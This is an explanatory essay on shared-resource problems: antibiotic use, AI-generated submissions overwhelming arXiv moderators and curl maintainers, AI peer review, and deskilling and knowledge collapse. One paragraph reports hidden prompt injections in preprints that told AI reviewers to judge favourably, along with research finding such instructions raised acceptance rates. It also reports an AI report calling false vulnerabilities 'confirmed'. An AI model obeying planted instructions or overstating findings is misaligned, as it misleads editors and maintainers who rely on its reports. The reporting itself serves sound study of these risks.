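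Meeting the first target means reducing deaths to about 4.46 million. The estimate of 4.71 million for 2021 is weak evidence that the world was already halfway there before the declaration, because the researchers had revised their methods since calculating the baseline, and infections other than COVID-19 fell during the pandemic. The researchers forecast that deaths will rise.

WHO's latest surveillance figures are for 2023, so it is too early to judge the declaration by its effect on deaths or resistance. Early figures on livestock aren't encouraging. Sales of antibiotics for animals rose slightly across the EU in 2024, according to EMA's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU*, and UK sales rose by 2% in 2025.

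### Is this a tragedy of the commons?

Antibiotics that still work are a shared stock, like the grass on Lloyd's pasture. Lloyd's herdsmen had open access, but in many countries patients need a doctor's prescription for antibiotics and farmers need a vet's. The problem in those countries is more that doctors and vets have good reasons to prescribe than that nobody can restrict access.

Anomaly accepts the comparison to a shared pasture for careless antibiotic use on farms outside Europe, but thinks it misleads as a general model. A pasture has at least a rough limit on how many cattle it can feed. Antibiotics have no comparable limit on the number of courses, because the point at which further use does more harm than good depends on diagnostic tests, vaccines and new drugs. He also warns against reducing every such problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating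 whatever the others do. Some farmers and lawmakers may be willing to adopt a common standard if others do too, but lack assurance that others will.

Weldon and colleagues accept that conserving antibiotics is a commons dilemma, but they identify eight related problems. Four of the nine are weakest-link problems, in which everyone's protection depends on the countries least able to contribute.

| Type of problem | Where it arises | What would help |
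|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | Conserving existing antibiotics | Limits on use that people trust others to keep |
| Volunteer's dilemma (two cases) | Paying for new antibiotics, and for new tests and other treatments | Sharing the cost among those who benefit |
| Weakest link (four cases) | Access to antibiotics, access to tests and other treatments, surveillance, infection prevention | Rich countries paying for capacity in poor ones |
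| Coordination and stag hunt (one case each) | Agreeing on common methods of surveillance | Shared standards, and help for countries that must change theirs |

The number nine depends on how finely one divides the subject, and the scheme does not show which problem causes the most deaths. But its practical point is sound. A cap on use does not pay for a new drug, and it may make investing in one less attractive.

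### People who cannot get antibiotics

For many people, the immediate danger is having no antibiotics. Weldon and colleagues cite a rough 2016 estimate that 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing drugs could treat, several times the number of deaths attributable to resistance. Lack of access also contributes to resistance, because untreated infections spread, and people who can afford only a partial course or a substandard drug may kill only the most susceptible bacteria.

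The Global Burden of Disease researchers compared two ways of saving lives between 2025 and 2050. Better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli* and many of the hardest infections to treat, could prevent 11 million. The 92 million must include many deaths from causes other than resistance, since the forecast of attributable deaths stays below 2 million a year. Even so, the estimate means that a policy judged only by how much it cuts antibiotic use could do great harm.

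Rich countries have a milder version of the problem. Statens Serum Institut's *No 46* (2025) reports that metronidazole, a common antibiotic, was unavailable in Denmark for a long period in 2024, and that doctors had to use unregistered imports. Shortages of older antibiotics that act on few species of bacteria can lead doctors to prescribe ones that act on more.

Access also complicates the economist's usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm that each use does to others. Suppose a course of antibiotics does other people 5 units of harm by making the drug less effective, but 8 units of good by stopping an infection from spreading. Other people are then 3 units better off, and if the patient cannot afford the drug, the government should subsidise it. A course given to a patient with a virus, which antibiotics cannot treat, does the same 5 units of harm without the benefit. Anomaly concludes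 that governments may want to tax some uses and subsidise others, which requires someone to tell them apart in clinics and on farms.

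## AI output that grows faster than people can check it

Telling useful submissions from useless ones takes a skilled person's time. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing a scientific paper, a report of a software flaw or a grant application, but it has reduced the effort of judging one much less. An author who submits one more paper spends little effort for a chance of acceptance, but the paper takes up some of the reviewers' attention, which all authors share.

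*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk by Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and services. Finding a security flaw and writing it up once took so much work that few people bothered without good reason, which limited how many reports maintainers received. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to find a flaw and make it sound alarming. Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but by early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30. If each report takes two hours to check, the time needed to confirm one real flaw rises from 12 hours to between 40 and 60.

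Research funders have had the same problem. The US National Institutes of Health limited each researcher to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after finding that AI tools had helped some submit more than 40 in a single round.

### Why waits grow faster than the workload

In the simplest model of a queue, submissions arrive at random and a checker deals with them one at a time, some quickly and some slowly. The average time a submission spends in the system, including the check itself, is

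time in system = 1/(capacity − arrivals),

where capacity and arrivals are weekly rates and the result is in weeks. Multiplying that time by the arrivals gives the average number of submissions in the system. With a capacity of 100 a week, the results are as follows.

| Arrivals a week | Average time in system | Submissions in system | Total delay one more submission causes others |
|---|---|---|---|
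| 80 | 0.05 weeks (8 hours) | 4 | 0.2 weeks |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks (17 hours) | 9 | 0.9 weeks |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (34 hours) | 19 | 3.8 weeks |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 | 99 weeks |

Raising submissions from 80 to 95 a week adds less than a fifth to the workload but makes the wait four times as long. The last column shows the externality, which is the total delay each submission causes other people. At 95 submissions a week, an author can expect to wait 0.2 weeks and adds 19 times that to other people's total wait, though each of them loses too little time to notice.

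If more than 100 submissions arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit. At 105 a week, about 260 submissions are waiting after a year. A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If 120 submissions a week arrive for ten weeks, about 200 pile up, and after arrivals drop back to 80 a week, the checker needs another ten weeks to clear them.

Checkers under pressure often read faster. Halving the time spent on each paper doubles capacity and may clear the queue, but more errors get through, so a short wait is poor evidence that checking has kept up. Overworked volunteers may also quit and not come back, which reduces the hours available in every later week.

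### A limit of two papers a month

arXiv is the world's largest preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is genuine research and belongs to the right subject, but they do not review it in detail.

Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its new policy. Annual growth averaged about 10% over the first eight years and about 40% over the next two. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

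arXiv had already tried several other restrictions. Gault (2026) describes how it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established author who would endorse them. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text with clear signs that nobody checked it, such as invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that anyone could enforce them at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

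Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. It received 42,152 submissions that October, the most ever in a month and 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had been growing by about 3% a month on average, so there is no sign of a slowdown, though one month of data isn't enough to tell how many there would have been without the cap.

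The total could still rise, partly because the cap limits each submitter but not the number of submitters, like a limit on each boat's catch in a fishery that anyone may join. The cap also applies only to the person who uploads the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round it by having different co-authors submit.

arXiv introduced the cap mainly to share moderators' time more fairly and to give itself time to improve its procedures. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers. Moderators spent so much time on these that good papers by other authors could wait for days or weeks.

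Suppose 34,000 people submit one paper a month and 600 heavy submitters send ten each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers per person would cut the total to 35,200 and the heavy submitters' share from 15% to about 3%. If the number of ordinary submitters then grew by a fifth, the total would reach 42,000, but the heavy submitters would still take up far less of the moderators' time than before. Such fast growth in one month is unlikely, so heavy submitters probably account for a smaller share of arXiv's papers than in this example, or their co-authors have taken over some of the uploading. How long careful authors wait would be a better test of the cap than the monthly total.

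Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on volunteers' spare time. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers count towards the limit. The rule will hold back some productive and careful people. But without it, moderators' time would still limit how quickly papers appear, and a careful author with one paper would wait behind an author with ten.

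### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

arXiv can turn away a thin paper, but the maintainers who look after a piece of software cannot safely turn away a correct report of a security flaw. By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, as the technology site Clubic reported that month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

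Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to a powerful AI model to find flaws in important software. The company also reports flaws to free software projects and lists many of them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck.

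| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws in all, so most were not yet in the ledger. On 8 October it said it was "bottlenecked" by the number of people available to validate findings. The queue therefore starts before reports reach any maintainer. Nearly 5,000 reports skipped validation because some maintainers had agreed to receive them unverified.

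The figure of 217 probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws as patched, including the 217. On that count, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Many reports were also recent, since more than 60% of the ledger's entries had appeared after 8 September. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, but its comparison over time is harder to discount. Garrity found in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since 8 September, while the number of possible flaws had grown by almost 12,000.

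Duplicates rose from 2 to well over 1,600 in the same period. Garrity had warned of this. The longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the same flaw, so a slow queue can add to the number of reports that need checking.

### Closing the bounties

Many software projects used to pay a bounty to anyone who reported a real flaw. When AI let people write reports with almost no effort, even a small chance of payment made sending one worthwhile. The curl project offered between $500 and $10,000 per flaw, and closed its scheme at the start of 2026 because of the volume of junk reports.

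Other bug bounties soon ran into trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other firms, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. The Internet Bug Bounty, which used donations to pay for reports on free software, also paused. HackerOne, which runs its reporting platform, said that discoveries had outgrown the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Without that money, the volunteers behind Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, could no longer pay rewards, though they still accept reports, according to Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties*.

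At curl, junk reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the workload kept growing. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that reports are now typically accurate, though far too long. Earlier in 2026, they were already arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and about 15% described a real vulnerability, the same share as before the surge in junk. It is unclear how much ending the bounty contributed to the improvement, because AI models were also getting better and Stenberg's early figures suggested that stopping payments had made little difference. In one week in October, the project received about ten reports a day.

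Better reports are in one way harder to deal with, because maintainers cannot dismiss them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the curl team considered ignoring all low-severity flaws. But if the team refuses to register a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it. The team decided that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws, but Stenberg accepts the risk because the flaws are not the worst ones. The team also limited each contributor to two open proposed code changes, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026.

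Stenberg describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded, and has worried about their health and his own. If some of them left, capacity would fall just as arrivals rose, and under the formula above, both changes would hurt the project.

### The flaws were there already

Finding a flaw is also a benefit, since attackers can use the same AI tools to look for it. Curl's mid-October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026, including one that could in rare circumstances have let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. By May, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 corrections in under a year. This work has made curl safer for its users, almost none of whom took part in it.

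It is hard to judge how much safer software has become. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed during the surge in reports. They had exploited two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. Many of the new reports at curl involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. But the low rate of exploitation may also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time.

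The number of reported software flaws might also fall. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and each fix leaves fewer to find, although new code adds more. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI tools will plateau within a few years, as an earlier method of automated testing did. The number of papers that people can write has no limit like the one on flaws in a program.

### Backlogs inside the laboratory

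AI can also move the bottleneck within a single research group. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that speeding up the early stages of research shifts the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking.

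These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of ideas is not necessarily harmful. A group that can choose the best ten of a hundred hypotheses may do better than one that has only ten. It also has to deal with its own backlog and can stop generating ideas whenever it likes. Groups burden other people when they send out results they have not properly checked and leave the checking to moderators and reviewers. The survey supports the claim that AI speeds up some stages of research more than others, but it does not measure how much checking scientists leave to others.

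### Can AI do the checking?

AI can check papers and reports as well as write them, and it can be useful without replacing human reviewers. Suppose 150 submissions arrive each week, reviewers can handle 100, and an AI screening tool correctly turns away 40%. That leaves 90 for the reviewers, and each spends an average of 0.1 weeks in the system. But if submissions grew by 40% a year, as at arXiv, the reviewers would reach their limit again in about four months unless the tool also improved.

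Computer science conferences have tested AI reviewing on a large scale. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews for the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI system pointed out vague comments and apparent misunderstandings to the reviewers. About 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative. This is good evidence that AI can improve human reviews, but reviewers still had to read every paper, and revising took extra time.

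AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system review every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) reports that the system covered 22,977 papers in less than a day. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. But human reviewers still did their usual work, and people made the decisions. Authors may also value a review for its suggestions, while a conference needs to know how many bad papers the system would let through and how many good ones it would stop.

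Some reviewers already leave the work to AI. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting. Reviewers who do this may be coping sensibly with too many papers, but an editor who believes that three people have read a paper may have only two people's opinions.

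Authors can also learn to please an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple instructions of this kind could raise acceptance to as much as 100%, though many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway. Newer models may be stricter and harder to fool, and a conference can remove hidden text before the review. Even then, authors who can run the same tool themselves can test versions of a paper until one passes. If the tool wrongly passes a bad paper 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an author who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

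AI code checks have had mixed results at curl. In May 2026, a report made with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent hours on them and accepted only one, which was of low severity. Anthropic later sent the project 45 more reports, and 19 of the first 34 Stenberg reviewed were not vulnerabilities. curl is a hard test because years of scrutiny have removed most of the easy flaws. AI tools help more when they review proposed code changes alongside people. Stenberg finds human reviewers better overall, but the AI often finds another problem or two after they have reviewed a complicated change.

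Checking takes much less work when a machine can test the claim directly. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however long it is. Security reports now often include code that triggers the flaw, which reporters used to find difficult to write. A person still has to decide whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper, or whether the flaw could hurt any real user. Reviewers who leave such judgements to AI may lose practice in making them. But most scientific papers report experiments or observations, and no program can confirm from the text alone that these took place.

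## Skills and public knowledge worn down by convenient help

People can check AI output only if they know how to do the work themselves, and most of them learned by doing it. An accountant who lets AI draft a report saves an afternoon but loses the practice of writing it. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message gets an answer in seconds, but the answer isn't posted on a public forum where the next programmer with the same error could find it.

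These choices affect two separate resources: people's skills in doing and checking work unaided, and the public pool of answers, articles and varied ideas. The skills largely belong to the individual, who has some reason to maintain them, but others depend on them too. Patients need doctors who notice a machine's mistakes, and trainees need someone to learn from. Reading an answer in the public pool does not use it up, but answers go out of date, so the pool loses value when people stop adding to it.

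### Meng's model of cognitive debt

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, treats lost skill as a kind of borrowing. Each person has some cognitive capital k, the ability to reason and check without AI. Each also has some cognitive debt b, the accumulated work that the person produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. In every period people choose the share a of their mental work to hand over to AI and the amount x of deliberate practice to do. The two stocks then change as follows:

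k(t+1) = (1 − δ) k(t) + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

b(t+1) = (1 + r) b(t) + d(a) − ρx

Skill decays at the rate δ, and people rebuild it by working unaided (ℓ(1 − a)) and by practising. Debt grows at the rate r, rises further with each task handed to AI (d(a)), and falls with practice. Using AI only as a tutor or for feedback does not count as handing work over.

In normal times, debt does not reduce output. A person's output is k multiplied by a factor that grows with AI use, so heavy users look productive. When the AI system fails, gives a confident wrong answer or is given an unfamiliar problem, AI helps less, and output also drops in proportion to debt.

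People in the model judge the risk of such a crisis by how often crises have happened recently, so each calm year makes them more confident and they hand more work to AI. The true risk depends on the ratio of total debt to total capital, which rises during the calm years, and on how much everyone relies on the same few AI systems. Meng calls the result a cognitive Minsky moment, after the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that calm in financial markets encourages dangerous borrowing.

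Suppose skill capital starts at 100 and debt at 10. Everyday work adds 2 units of skill and 1 unit of debt a year, and nobody practises. Skill decays by 4% a year and debt grows by 10%, the rates in one of Meng's simulations. People at first put the chance of a crisis at 30% a year, and they lower that estimate by a tenth after each year without one. The true annual probability is 1 − e^(−0.3b/k), where b is debt and k is skill capital.

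| Year | Capital | Debt | Debt ÷ capital | Perceived risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 91 | 22 | 0.24 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 83 | 42 | 0.50 | 10% | 14% |
| 15 | 77 | 74 | 0.95 | 6% | 25% |

People start out too cautious and end up too confident, although nothing has gone wrong in fifteen years. In Meng's model, they would also have used AI more as their fear faded, so the true risk would have risen faster.

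Much of this follows from Meng's assumptions that debt compounds, that it does so faster than skill decays, and that heavy AI users learn too little from their remaining work to make up for it. Meng argues that debt compounds because gaps in understanding make later learning harder. That is plausible, but old debts might also fade as tasks go out of date. If existing debt in the example shrank by 10% a year instead of growing, the total would stay at 10, and the true risk in year 15 would be about 4%. Meng's proof that the debt ratio rises throughout a calm period also leaves out deliberate practice, although people elsewhere in the model choose to do some.

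Meng also assumes the gap between perceived and true risk. The introduction presents this gap as a necessary result of rational learning, but Meng later concedes that people who understood how debt drives risk would not necessarily relax in calm years. Meng did not fit the model to data, and chose the simulation's numbers for illustration. The model explains how a danger could build up unnoticed, but does not establish whether one is building up now.

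In Meng's model, even people who correctly foresee their own loss of skill use AI too much because they ignore three harms to others. Their debt makes a general crisis more likely and more severe. Their lost skill leaves society with fewer people who can spot errors and teach beginners. Their higher output raises the standard by which employers judge everyone else, so others have to use more AI to keep up. Meng derives a tax equal to the total cost of these harms.

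Meng also predicts that the most skilled people will eventually fall behind the less skilled, because they gain most from AI, use it most and so lose the most skill. This prediction holds only if AI helps experts more than beginners. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study of customer support in which AI helped less experienced workers most. Meng accepts that the prediction reverses in such cases, with beginners losing skill faster.

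### How accurate advice could erode general knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a loss of shared knowledge that can happen without any AI failure or misjudgement. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and also a little about the disease. Knowledge of the patient helps the doctor at once, but knowledge of the disease adds to a stock that all doctors share, so hardly any of its value returns to the doctor who contributed it. If AI gives good advice about each patient, doctors sensibly put in less effort and so add less to the shared stock.

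The stock needs constant renewal because the world changes. Acemoglu and his co-authors measure it by X, the precision of the community's best estimate of how things stand. If N is the information people add in a period and D is the amount of change in the world, then

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + N) + D.

With D = 0.1 and N = 5, for instance, X stays at 5. If AI halves the effort people make, N falls to 2.5 and X to about 3.9. In the full model, X then falls further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying their own case and so make even less effort.

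Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people's effort to learn responds to its reward. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Above that level, general knowledge can collapse completely and not recover. A community then avoids collapse only if it starts with enough general knowledge, and if AI advice is accurate enough, no starting amount is sufficient. Below an elasticity of 4, better AI reduces general knowledge without destroying it. In both cases, improving AI accuracy beyond a certain point leaves people worse off in the long run.

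Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this elasticity. It probably varies between occupations. In its summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the Stone Center notes that professions with mandatory training should be less vulnerable, because their members have to learn regardless of the reward. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in the model never overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change its results about stability.

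The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in fields such as protein design. When Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it still shrinks unless AI's contribution is large.

The harms in the two models have to be measured differently. The harm Meng describes would show up in tests of what people can do when AI is unavailable or wrong. The loss that Acemoglu and his co-authors describe could happen even if every user makes excellent decisions, so measuring it would require tracking what people contribute to shared knowledge.

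### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a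 fall of about a fifth.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer. The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many examinations as before. Busy doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection lasted. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

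The examinations with AI give further reason for doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Pooled trials had led doctors to expect AI to raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so something other than lost skill may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials had already lost skill from using it.

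A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
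|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error barely rules out a fall as steep as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

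Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term ability but less so about a sudden outage, because the doctors affected would have been using AI the day before.

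Outside colonoscopy, the evidence is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Meng relies partly on a 2023 experiment in which consultants did worse with AI than without it on problems beyond the system's abilities. This is evidence that people trusted AI too much while using it, not that they had lost a skill. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who had written essays with a chatbot later did worse unaided than people who had never used one, but the study was small and short.

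### Why AI tutors help in some trials and harm in others

Education offers stronger tests, because researchers can assign AI help at random and then examine students. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial the two partners ran with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Over eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes taught about 15 hours of lessons built around Google's Gemini chatbot. Their students gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

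Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. About a fifth of the students lack complete results, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain also includes any benefit from working in pairs on a new device.

A larger trial, with 7,200 university students, found a similar gain. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors, coaches that ask questions and role-playing exercises. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI, most of which were supervised and on paper.

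An earlier experiment found that AI help can also do harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints prepared with teachers. Both groups did better during practice than students without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as students who had never had it.

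| Trial | AI help | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Lessons that teachers built around Gemini | +0.26 standard deviations |
| 19 universities | Tools that each course's instructor designed | +0.26 to +0.32 standard deviations |
| Turkey | Hints prepared with teachers | About none |
| Turkey | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower |

The difference most likely comes from whether students still did the thinking. In Sierra Leone, Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76.4%. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey would give students the answer if they asked.

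Li and colleagues blame the earlier negative results on generic tools and on tools imposed from above. Their trial cannot confirm this, because every class that received AI used a tool its instructor had designed. The Turkish experiment supports the point about generic tools, since only the ordinary chatbot did harm.

The trials suggest that AI help can build skill as well as replace it, so the total hours people spend with AI are a poor measure of the damage. But results from schools may not apply at work, because employers pay for finished work rather than learning, and an employee with a deadline has little reason to choose a hint over an answer. The tutor trials also lasted from a few weeks to a few terms, too short to show what happens over a career.

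### Calculators, search engines and autopilots

People have often worried about losing skills to new tools, and Kallel and El Louadi cite that history as one objection to the idea of knowledge collapse. Calculators are the usual example. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that most pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where long-term use seemed to hinder learning basic arithmetic.

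That is good evidence that a tool can take over a task without ruining the skill, but schools kept teaching and testing arithmetic. A calculator also does one narrow job and almost never gets it wrong, so an adult who forgets long division loses little. AI covers writing, diagnosis and programming, and its mistakes are harder to notice.

Autopilots are a closer comparison, because pilots must take over when the autopilot fails. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well by hand, but many had trouble with the mental side of flying, such as keeping track of their position without the computer. Aviation has coped, partly because regulators make pilots pass regular simulator checks, which most office work does not have. The history therefore supports the view that societies can live with automation of important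 skills, at least where someone tests those skills and pays for practice.

Search engines may have weakened people's memory for facts, but they also sent readers to the pages that held the answers, and some of those readers went on to contribute. A chatbot can answer without sending readers to those pages, so chatbots might do lasting harm to public knowledge even if search did not.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

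Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and to mathematics forums, where it was then less helpful (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024). Popular and unpopular posts declined similarly, so chatbots were not just replacing trivial questions.

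Given this comparison, ChatGPT probably caused much of the fall. How much the fall harms public knowledge is harder to judge. As Kallel and El Louadi note, the same reasoning may continue in private chats, company wikis and AI training data. Then the knowledge still exists, but strangers can no longer read it, correct it or vote on it. If AI companies train on the chats, some of it returns to the public through their products, on terms the companies set.

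Programmers who get quicker answers may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi think this could refute the collapse model, and call for researchers to measure it. A count of questions on one site is not enough to show whether it happens.

Wikipedia shows a milder version of the pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and attributed this to AI answers and social media. A fall in page views doesn't itself remove information, but Wikipedia recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers, so fewer readers now could mean fewer corrections several years later. That delay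 makes the harm hard to notice.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The public pool is also more useful when its contents vary. In 2024 Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some of whom could get story ideas from AI. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, and the least creative writers benefited most. But those stories were also more alike than those written without AI. As in the herdsman's problem, each writer had good reason to accept the help, but together their choices made the collection less varied.

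How much variety disappears depends on the system. Padmakumar and He found in 2024 that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback, but not with the version without this training. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite effect in an experiment with more than 800 participants. People who saw many AI-written ideas before offering their own produced a more varied set overall, though individual ideas were no better.

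Sameness is therefore a well-supported risk of some common ways of using AI, but not every use has to produce it. Each experiment also covered only a single task, so the results don't establish whether books, research or advertising have become more uniform. Writers who notice that everyone's stories sound alike also have a reason to do something different.

### Models trained on their own output

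AI systems get much of their information from text that people publish, so a decline in human writing could eventually harm AI as well. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described what they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on text, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The output lost its variety and became steadily worse.

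When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one article in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model writes 1,000 new articles, each with the same probability of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If none does, and the next model learns only from those articles, it has no way to learn about the disease. Each later generation of models may lose other topics.

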